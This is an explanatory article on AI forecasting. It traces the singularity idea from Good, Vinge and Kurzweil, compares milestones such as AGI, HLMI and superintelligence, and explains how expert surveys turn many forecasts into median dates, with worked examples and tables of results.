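# Gradual or sudden: how long the passage beyond human intelligence may take, and what a median date for it means

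## What is the singularity, and why is it hard to give it a date?

The technological singularity is the point or period in which machines surpass human intelligence and people begin to lose the ability to foresee what will change. It is a hypothesis about where artificial intelligence (AI) leads, and even people who accept it disagree about when it will happen, how long it will take and what would count as reaching it. Some imagine it happening in a single night in a laboratory, while others, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, expect a period rather than a single event. Forecasters still tend to give one year, which means little unless the reader knows which milestone it refers to.

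### Origins of the idea

The core argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

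Good's argument doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. If the first machine needs two years to design its successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before, the steps last two years, one year, six months and so on, and their total stays under four years however many there are. If every step instead takes two years, perhaps because each improvement is harder to find than the last, ten generations take twenty years. Good's premises hold in both cases, although the word "explosion" fits only the first.

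The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge attached the word "singularity" to this argument and put dates on it. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt in print. The famous version, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge admitted that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

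Those dates rested mostly on computer hardware. Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, links between person and machine so close that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on faster machines. Vinge reported that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 had accepted an estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. That meant between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, and that the hardware of the day might therefore fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if they were right, the singularity might never come.

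The word is older than Vinge's use of it. He quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled talking with John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, about how technology and ways of life kept changing faster, as if approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, only more of it. Vinge thought the superhuman mind was the essential part, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. So the term has had two meanings almost from the start, one about minds and one about the pace of change.

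The best-known date for the singularity, around 2045, comes from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who is now a researcher at Google. His book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) repeats two forecasts from his earlier books. The first is that by 2029 a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which nobody can tell an AI from a human in a text conversation. The second is that around 2045 people will have merged with AI and extended their minds many millions of times over, which is what he means by the singularity. He calls the term a metaphor and does not expect any rate of change to become infinite. In September 2026, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, an article on the Hungarian site itmania.hu, reported that he was standing by his old forecast.

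Kurzweil dates the singularity by extending a curve. By his figures, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months, and at the time of writing a dollar bought some 11,200 times as much as in 2005. No point on a smooth curve stands out as the singularity, so the date depends on the threshold the forecaster chooses. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil's 2005 book ruled out the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. He chose the mid-2040s because the computing capacity that people then produce each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. If he had set the threshold at a million times instead, the date would come about thirteen years earlier, assuming a sixteen-month doubling and level spending.

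Vinge and Kurzweil may agree about when machines will surpass humans, even though Vinge dates the singularity "by 2030" and Kurzweil "around 2045". Kurzweil expects an AI that can pass his test in 2029 to be far beyond the best humans in most fields already, which is close to what Vinge meant by the singularity. Kurzweil's 2045 date is for a different event, the remaking of human beings.

### AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

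Researchers who make forecasts today mostly avoid the word "singularity" and ask about narrower milestones. The most common is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI about as capable as people across most mental work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related terms. The definition in OpenAI's founding charter covers most economically valuable work. Another scores AI systems against a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory; on that scale, GPT-4 reached 27 percent and GPT-5, in 2025, reached 57 percent. A stricter definition compares AI with the best human professionals at virtually every mental task.

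The big surveys of AI researchers use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as their milestone. Katja Grace and colleagues, who have surveyed thousands of researchers, ask when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The philosopher Toby Ord quotes this wording in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). "Every task" includes physical work, and "more cheaply" means that the cost of running the machine counts too. Sarma and colleagues note that an older survey gave the same name to an easier milestone, machines that do no worse than an ordinary person in most professions.

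Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. Vinge distinguished two kinds. A mind of human quality that runs a million times faster would be "weakly" superhuman, and he thought most speculation was about this kind. "Strong" superhumanity would mean a higher quality of thought. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living through a thousand years as a dog.

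Forecasters who foresee the same machine may be right or wrong depending on which milestone they name. Suppose that in 2035 an AI does nearly all office work, from bookkeeping to legal drafting, as well as a competent professional does. Robots can rewire an old house, but slowly and at three times an electrician's price. A forecaster who predicted "AGI by 2035" can claim to be right. One who predicted "HLMI by 2035", in the recent wording, is wrong because people still do some tasks better and more cheaply. One who predicted "superintelligence by 2035" is also wrong, because the AI matches good professionals but does not greatly exceed the best.

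### Why the threshold is vague

Careful definitions help less as the milestone gets closer. Ord illustrates this in an essay for Forethought with hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds. From below, they talk about what it will be like to stand inside the cloud, and then above it. After some hours they notice a faint haze. Visibility falls to ten metres, then nine, then eight, and later improves until the haze is gone and everyone agrees that they are above the clouds. They were certainly inside the cloud at some point, but no one could name the minute when they entered it.

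Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers climb through and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Some commentators conclude that the terms are useless, but Ord does not, because the hikers needed both ideas to plan for the climb, bringing ropes for the fog and cameras for the view. The ideas were less useful at the cloud's edges than on the ground. Ord says it is already "a bit misty": in February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that the leading AI systems should count as AGI, and Ord, who would set the bar somewhat higher, grants that the matter is debatable. He therefore uses a threshold based on consequences for his own forecasts, which is when AI will be able to bring about civilisational change, for instance by doubling the global rate of technological progress or by leaving half of all people permanently unemployable. That threshold is better for planning, though it too would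 be hard to pin to a year.

AI's abilities do not all advance together. As of December 2026, AI systems have passed the best humans in some fields, including parts of mathematics, but are still behind in others.

Public statements from late 2026 show the boundary problem. In *Welcome to the singularity*, published in *Fortune* on 21 November, Kahn (2026) reported that Silicon Valley's leaders say the turning point has already come. Two weeks later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. People who sell AI have their own reasons to make such claims, but an outsider could not show either statement to be false because, as Sanders points out, the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold.

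### The speed of the passage

Researchers usually call the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A passage of thirty years is slow on this scale. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) uses the older terms "hard", for a takeoff of minutes to days, and "soft", for one of perhaps many months or years. Sarma's soft takeoff is therefore Bostrom's moderate one, and two people who both expect a "gradual" takeoff may expect lengths that differ by a factor of ten or more.

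A single date for "the singularity" is most misleading if the change is gradual. If machines went from human level to superintelligence within a week, AGI and superintelligence would almost always fall in the same calendar year, so the choice of definition would hardly matter. If the passage took thirty years, two sensible definitions could give dates decades apart, even among people who agreed on every fact about the machines.

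Sarma insists that takeoff speed refers to the rate at which machines' intelligence changes, which does not directly measure how fast the world around people changes. He blames the confusion between the two on the word "explosion", which suggests blast and wreckage. He argues that if engineers have designed the first self-improving systems correctly, so that they reliably act on human values, a hard takeoff would disrupt the world less than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with more information and skill. That is a big assumption, and Sarma himself observes that a soft takeoff may leave people time to step in when the early systems turn out to have flaws. His distinction holds even if a reader rejects his conclusion, since a very capable machine might have little effect for a while, and a modest one might have a large effect once millions of people use it.

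The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues makes a similar but more practical distinction between three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is used in widely available products and workflows; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045 may both be correct. If they are, the transition from human-level AI to a changed society will take at least fifteen years, even if the machines go from human level to far beyond it in two weeks.

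## How do surveys turn many guesses into one median date?

The best-known survey date for HLMI is 2047. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues calculated it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* from an October 2023 survey, and published the results in a journal two years later. Of the 2,778 AI researchers who took part, 1,714 gave usable answers about HLMI. Their combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, though possibly none of them named that year. To produce the date, Grace and colleagues had to decide whom to invite, how to describe the milestone, how to ask for a probability, what kind of curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. Some of these decisions can move the date by ten years or more.

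### Whom to ask

Grace and colleagues wanted respondents who know the technology at first hand, so they looked for everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459, of whom 15% responded. The invitation offered $50 and described the subject only as the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong views about superhuman machines less reason to volunteer. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

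A low response rate does little harm if the people who don't respond think like those who do. To check, the team compared 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and authors with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely than average to take part. Citation counts made no significant difference to the HLMI dates, but respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the others did. A survey with a different mix of countries would therefore have produced a different median date.

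The mix of respondents mattered even more in an older and smaller survey. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported polling four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI in Oxford, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They received 170 answers from 549 invitations, with a response rate of 65% among the AGI attendees and 10% in the Greek association. The AGI attendees' median date was 2040, while the other groups' medians fell between 2048 and 2050. The combined median was also 2040, in large part because AGI attendees supplied 72 of the 170 answers.

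The Forecasting Research Institute instead keeps a standing panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP, who answer new questions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe them as the kind of people policymakers would consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a large forecasting tournament. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, compared with an estimated 16 minutes for the survey by Grace and colleagues. The institute gets more thought per answer, but from far fewer people, whom it selected itself.

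### Wording the milestone

Grace and colleagues added two instructions to their strict definition of HLMI, which covers every task and takes cost into account. Respondents were to "think feasibility, not adoption", so 2047 is an estimate of when machines could do all the work, whether or not anyone uses them. Respondents were also to assume that scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption". Those who saw a real chance that war or collapse would stop research had to ignore it, so their actual median dates would be later than the ones they gave.

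Small changes in a question's wording can have large effects on the dates people give. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some participants about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about the full automation of labour. The second group gave dates decades later, even though the two events sound nearly the same.

Müller and Bostrom set the older and easier version of the HLMI milestone, which requires only typical human performance in most professions. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for their questionnaire because they feared that "AGI" or "singularity" would associate it with one camp. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines LEAP's current milestone, AGI, as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly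 non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI lawyer that costs three times as much as a human one could count towards LEAP's AGI but not towards the newer version of HLMI, which also requires robots that can do physical work such as wiring a house.

### Three pairs of year and probability

A respondent who names a single year gives no hint of how sure they are. Grace and colleagues therefore asked each person for three pairs of year and probability, and they did so in two formats, which they assigned at random:

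- In the fixed-probability format, respondents said how many years it would take until HLMI had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible.
- In the fixed-year format, respondents gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other questions used 50 years as the last point. The 40 was a slip in an earlier survey, and the team kept it so that results would stay comparable.)

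The team then discarded answers in which the probability fell as time went on, which is impossible. Where someone had typed "2033" instead of "10", the team converted it to "10".

Both formats measure the same belief, so a perfectly consistent person would trace the same curve in either. But the combined forecast put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, among people who received fixed probabilities, and twice as far away, 34 years, in 2057, among those who received fixed years. The published 2047 lies between the two because about half of the respondents received each format.

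This gap already appears in the raw answers, so the curve fitting doesn't cause it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the data for AI Impacts, tabulates those answers. In the fixed-probability format, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. In the fixed-year format, the median answers were a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. Questions about single occupations show the same pattern. The median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by then, but only about 15% of those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% chose 2043 or later.

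One plausible reason is that each format hints at an answer. Asking for the year when the probability reaches 90% suggests that it will get there at some point, and a respondent who disagrees has to write "never". The fixed-year format lets a doubtful respondent put 5% in every box. Grace and colleagues found that the format had the same effect in 2016 and 2022, and they count this as evidence against the accuracy of such forecasts. If a change that should be irrelevant moves the date by 17 years, respondents probably don't have a definite date in mind.

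### Fitting a curve to each person's answers

A forecast of three points leaves most years without a probability. Someone who gives a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40, for example, hasn't given one for 27 years. Analysts need each person's probability for every year to combine answers given in different formats, or to compare surveys whose "in 20 years" refers to different calendar years. They get these probabilities by fitting each person's answers with a cumulative curve, which starts at zero and rises towards 100% over time.

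Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Its density at t years from now is

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k), for t greater than 0.

The number k sets the curve's shape, and θ stretches it along the time axis. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. If k is a whole number, the curve describes the wait for the kth random event when such events come once every θ years on average. With k = 1 it becomes the exponential distribution, in which the chance of arrival in the coming year stays the same until the event happens. With a larger k, that chance starts near zero and rises.

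The gamma family suits this task because it gives no probability to the past, allows a long tail of late dates, and can fit forecasters who expect either early or late dates by varying two numbers. For example, a respondent might put the 10%, 50% and 90% points at 5, 20 and 50 years, the median answers for HLMI in the fixed-probability format. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at those three points, which is close enough.

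The fit isn't always so close. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but in general not through three, so the fitting procedure minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski objects that this measure treats a gap of a few percentage points as equally small wherever it falls. One respondent gave a probability of 90% at 150 years, where the fitted curve was at 99.98%. The gap is only about ten percentage points, but it changes the odds from 9 to 1 to roughly 5,000 to 1. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

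Adamczewski also points out that nobody who analysed the survey had justified choosing the gamma distribution. But when he replaced it with curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed. He isn't sure why, though he suspects that the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones.

### Combining the curves

How the curves are merged matters far more. For each year, Grace and colleagues average the probabilities that the respondents' curves have reached by that year. These averages form a new curve, and the median date is the year in which it crosses 50%.

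In an invented example, three forecasters have exponential curves with median dates 5, 15 and 60 years away. The table gives the number of years until each forecast reaches a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Forecast | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 0.8 | 5 | 17 |
| Middle forecaster | 2.3 | 15 | 50 |
| Late forecaster | 9.1 | 60 | 199 |
| Mean of the three years | 4.1 | 26.7 | 89 |
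| Median of the three years | 2.3 | 15 | 50 |
| Average of the three curves | 1.7 | 14.3 | 106 |

The median of the forecasters' medians is 15 years, but the late forecaster raises their mean to 26.7. Averaging the curves gives a median of 14.3 years, close to the middle forecaster's. At that point the early forecaster's curve is at 86%, the middle one's at 48% and the late one's at 15%, which average 50%. The averaged curve takes 106 years to reach 90%, compared with 50 for the middle forecaster's, because after 106 years the late forecaster's curve is still at 71% while the other two are at almost 100%. The early forecaster makes the averaged curve reach 10% sooner than the middle forecaster's does.

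Someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should believe the averaged curve. It is wider than a typical individual's forecast because it combines disagreement between people with each person's own doubt. Murphy and colleagues found that the two contributed about equally for LEAP's first questions, with disagreement accounting for 51% of the total variation. For its headline figures, though, LEAP asks each expert for a 25%, a 50% and a 75% point and usually reports the median of the 50% answers. A LEAP date and a date from Grace and colleagues are both "the median forecast", but they are calculated differently.

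Adamczewski prefers to take the median of all respondents' probabilities in each year, though he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. In the real data, as in the example, the median curve starts below the averaged one and later overtakes it. He also pooled the answers about HLMI and about full automation of labour with equal weight, which gave a median date of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would rather people quote the 20% and 80% dates than any single year. In this pooled forecast, a quarter of the experts had a probability below 1% by 2048, and another quarter had one above 60%. The narrow band around the averaged curve in the published charts can mislead because it shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how far the respondents agree.

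Some forecasting specialists recommend another method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to people who are nearly certain. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, one of 1% and 10% and the other of 0.1% and 10%. Their ordinary averages are almost the same, at 5.5% and 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%. The method fails on this survey because in almost any year some respondents' curves are at practically 0% or 100%, and a single such curve can pull the whole result to that extreme.

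Averaging the years is the worst choice, since a forecast cannot be earlier than now but can be as late as anyone likes. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could pick any year up to 5000. For a 50% chance of HLMI, their median answer was 2040 and their mean was 2081. If one of the 163 people who gave a year had changed their answer from 2100 to 5000, the mean would have risen by about 18 years and the median would not have changed. A newspaper could therefore have reported either 2040 or 2081 from the same poll without making a calculation error.

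### People who answer "never"

Some respondents think the milestone will never come, and analysts have to decide how to count them. Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick "never" and excluded those who did from both the median and the mean. Only 7 people (4.1%) ticked "never" for the 50% point, so excluding them hardly affects the median of 2040. If all 170 had counted, the median would have moved from the 82nd earliest answer to a point between the 85th and the 86th. For the 90% point, 28 people (16.5%) ticked "never", so the published median of 2075 covers only respondents who thought 90% confidence would ever be justified.

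In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues kept respondents who answered "never" and entered that answer as 100,000,000 years. This does no harm in their method, because such a person's curve stays near zero over any period of interest and pulls the average curve down a little. They report that the exact size of the number made no difference, but it matters greatly when averaging the years themselves. In the fixed-probability format, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years. Four entries of "never" among the 875 answers would be enough to produce that mean.

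The example of the three invented forecasters shows how much the treatment of doubters matters when there are more of them. If the late forecaster switches to "never" and the analyst counts that as 0% for every year, the averaged curve crosses 50% after 18.6 years and never rises above 67%. If the analyst drops that person instead, the median falls to 8.3 years, less than half as long, even though the other two forecasters have not changed their views.

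### Dates that assume the event will happen

A survey can also ask whether AGI will arrive separately from when. In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability of AGI before 2100, and then for the date if it does arrive by then. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% point of 2039 and a 75% point of 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

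The year by which these experts think AGI is as likely as not is later than 2050, because the 2050 median assumes that AGI comes before 2100. Multiplying the conditional curve by 0.8, the chance that AGI comes before 2100, gives the unconditional curve. It reaches 50% where the conditional curve reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional curve's 50% point in 2050 and its 75% point in 2065, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median at about 2057.

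The correction grows quickly as doubt about AGI arriving before 2100 increases. If the chance of arrival by then were 60%, the median date would be when the conditional curve reaches 83%, some time after 2065. If the chance were below 50%, there would be no median date before 2100, however early the conditional median was.

The figure of 2057 is only an illustration, because it is calculated from the medians of two separate questions, and the same expert need not be in the middle on both. If the people who doubt that AGI will come also tend to date it late, a calculation from each person's own answers could give a different year. Removing the condition that AGI will come can still only make the date later. The institute's heading for this result, AGI before 2100 with a median forecast of 2050, combines the two answers in a way that makes the condition easy to miss.

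### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP also asks its forecasters when more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI will exist. The institute wants to score the forecasts later, so it needs an outcome it can look up. Because the threshold for AGI is so vague, a vote may be the best available. But each answer then combines a belief about machines with a belief about the panel.

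This caused a dispute over LEAP's first report in November 2025. The panelists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid one. But the panelists had been asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote may well have a 90% chance of winning.

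*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, calculates how far an expert's probability of rapid progress could differ from the expert's forecast of the panel's answer. In its example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel would pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress was rapid and 20% probability if it wasn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If the question is what share of the panelists will pick "rapid", the best answer depends on the scoring rule. By titotal's calculation, it is about 35% when the penalty is the squared error, as it was for LEAP, and about 20% when the penalty is the absolute error. Few people do such calculations in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted to answering with the probability of rapid progress instead,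 and titotal concludes that nobody can now tell which question the others answered.

By 2 December 2025, the institute had changed the text to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger defended the design. Murphy argued that asking people to forecast others' judgements lets the institute reward accuracy. Karger argued that the issue had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal largely agreed with him on this.

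Bouchard separately complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, which might have pushed every answer upwards. Murphy replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, which leaves room for slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

The AGI question of 2026 avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities, because a majority either agrees that AGI has arrived or doesn't, and an expert can give that event a probability. But the answers still depend on when the panel will recognize AGI, as well as on when the machines will reach it. An expert who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2045, but expects colleagues to take five years to acknowledge it, should answer 2050.

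## What dates have the surveys given, and how well have such forecasts done?

Researchers have been asking people when human-level AI will arrive for more than fifty years. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, polled people at a lecture series at University College London. Most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). Seth Baum and two colleagues polled attendees of a conference on AGI in 2009, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled a conference in Oxford in 2011. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues knew of 19 such surveys when they wrote *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The combined forecasts all fell after 2030, most of them between 2035 and 2050, but most of those made since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070.

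### Medians from 1972 to 2026

The most comparable dates come from a series of surveys by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first in the series, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Grace and colleagues put the HLMI question to new samples in 2022 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019 using their own milestone. The table below also includes answers from 421 volunteers who took an online survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, around the end of 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, reported those answers.

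The last rows hold forecasts from outside the surveys. Metaculus is a website where thousands of people compete at forecasting. The harder of its two popular questions on general AI, as Alexander describes it in *Through a Glass Darkly*, requires a system to answer expert-level questions on any subject, pass programming interviews, assemble a Lego set, pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, two analysts who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave dates for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

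| Asked | Who answered | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie's lecture audience | roughly human-level machine intelligence | most said 2022 or later |
| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom's conference attendees | human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups (Müller and Bostrom) | most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 (single groups 2040 to 2050) |
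| 2016 | 352 researchers (Grace and colleagues) | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 researchers (Zhang and colleagues) | over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers (Grace and colleagues) | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers (Grace and colleagues) | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2047 |
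| 2024–25 | 421 volunteers (Epoch AI) | HLMI | 2030 |
| 2026 | LEAP's experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI: nearly all non-physical professional work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| 2026 | LEAP's superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | the same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | transformative AI | 2060 |
| 2022 | Cotra | transformative AI | 2040 |
| 2023 | Metaculus | general AI, by the tests above | 2039 |
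| 2025 | Metaculus | the same | 2031 |

The survey dates jumped from 2040 to 2061 after 2013, held steady for a decade and then changed again. Only the last change is good evidence that experts changed their minds. The first doesn't show that they lost confidence, because the surveys had different respondents and Müller and Bostrom's milestone was easier to reach. As Grace and colleagues remarked in 2017, an easier milestone should produce an earlier date, other things being equal.

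The same problem affects the 2019 survey, whose date of 2060 appears to closely match those from the surveys before and after it. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. They also combined the answers differently, and their method gives 2058 instead of 2061 for the 2016 data.

Their survey included one comparison that avoids most of these difficulties. They asked the people who had answered in 2016 about HLMI again, using the original wording. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the median date moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years. With so few respondents the change was not statistically significant, but it gives no support to the idea that experts' forecasts get closer to the right date as it approaches.

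The HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by one year in the previous six years. The 2023 survey covered four more publication venues, but respondents from the new and old venues gave HLMI dates only about three months apart. ChatGPT, which appeared between the two surveys, is the obvious candidate for the cause, but the data cannot establish that. Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method still described those results as "coming soon".

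Some researchers have tried to calculate a date from an explicit model rather than rely on judgement, for example from the computing power that a brain-like system would need. Grace and colleagues list several of these attempts. The models' medians run from 2052 to beyond the year 3000, so they are no less scattered than the survey results.

### HLMI and the full automation of labour

The surveys by Grace and colleagues contain a more troubling disagreement, because it arose among people the researchers had picked at random from the same population. In each survey, most respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive, while a smaller group estimated when labour would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

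| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. Full automation in this sense should therefore arrive by the time HLMI does, or very soon after. Both questions concern what is feasible, so slow adoption by employers cannot explain the 69-year gap.

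Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that no major disruption would interrupt science, which should make its dates somewhat earlier. And before respondents dated full automation, they dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named and dated an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs.

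The respondents' choices for that hardest job look odd in December 2026. In 2023 the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. These are the respondents' own professions, or close to them, and people may see difficulties in their own work that they overlook in other people's.

Alexander's more general explanation is that when people have no settled opinion, a question's wording can change their answer. In a 2010 American poll, more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than supported letting "homosexuals" do so. He doubts that the respondents thought these were different people. Most had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. Many AI researchers are in the same position when asked about human-level AI, since building a better vision program doesn't require a view on the subject.

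Answers to a third question in the survey give the HLMI date some support. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how long they had worked in their area, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks the field covered a quarter of the distance, the rest would take another fifteen years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. Most respondents also thought progress had sped up during their careers, so the projection is, if anything, too long. But it applies to single areas of research, and doesn't show how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

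The dates 2047 and 2116 come from the same survey and from comparable people, whatever the cause of the gap. A writer who quotes only 2047 leaves out a second answer to nearly the same question.

### Different groups, different dates

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who ran his own survey, criticised Müller and Bostrom's sample in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Only 29 of their 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, and many of the rest were AGI researchers, who might be expected to believe that general intelligence is coming soon.

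Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In the 2016 survey, those who had taken their first degree in Asia put HLMI 30 years away, and those who had taken it in North America put it 74 years away. The medians for the two countries with the most respondents were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Neither citation counts nor years in the field predicted a person's date, as they should have if more knowledge pulled people towards the right answer.

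The AI Digest's volunteers gave the earliest median in the table. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Most had come to the survey through the AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter, so they already followed news about fast AI progress. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Three-quarters gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

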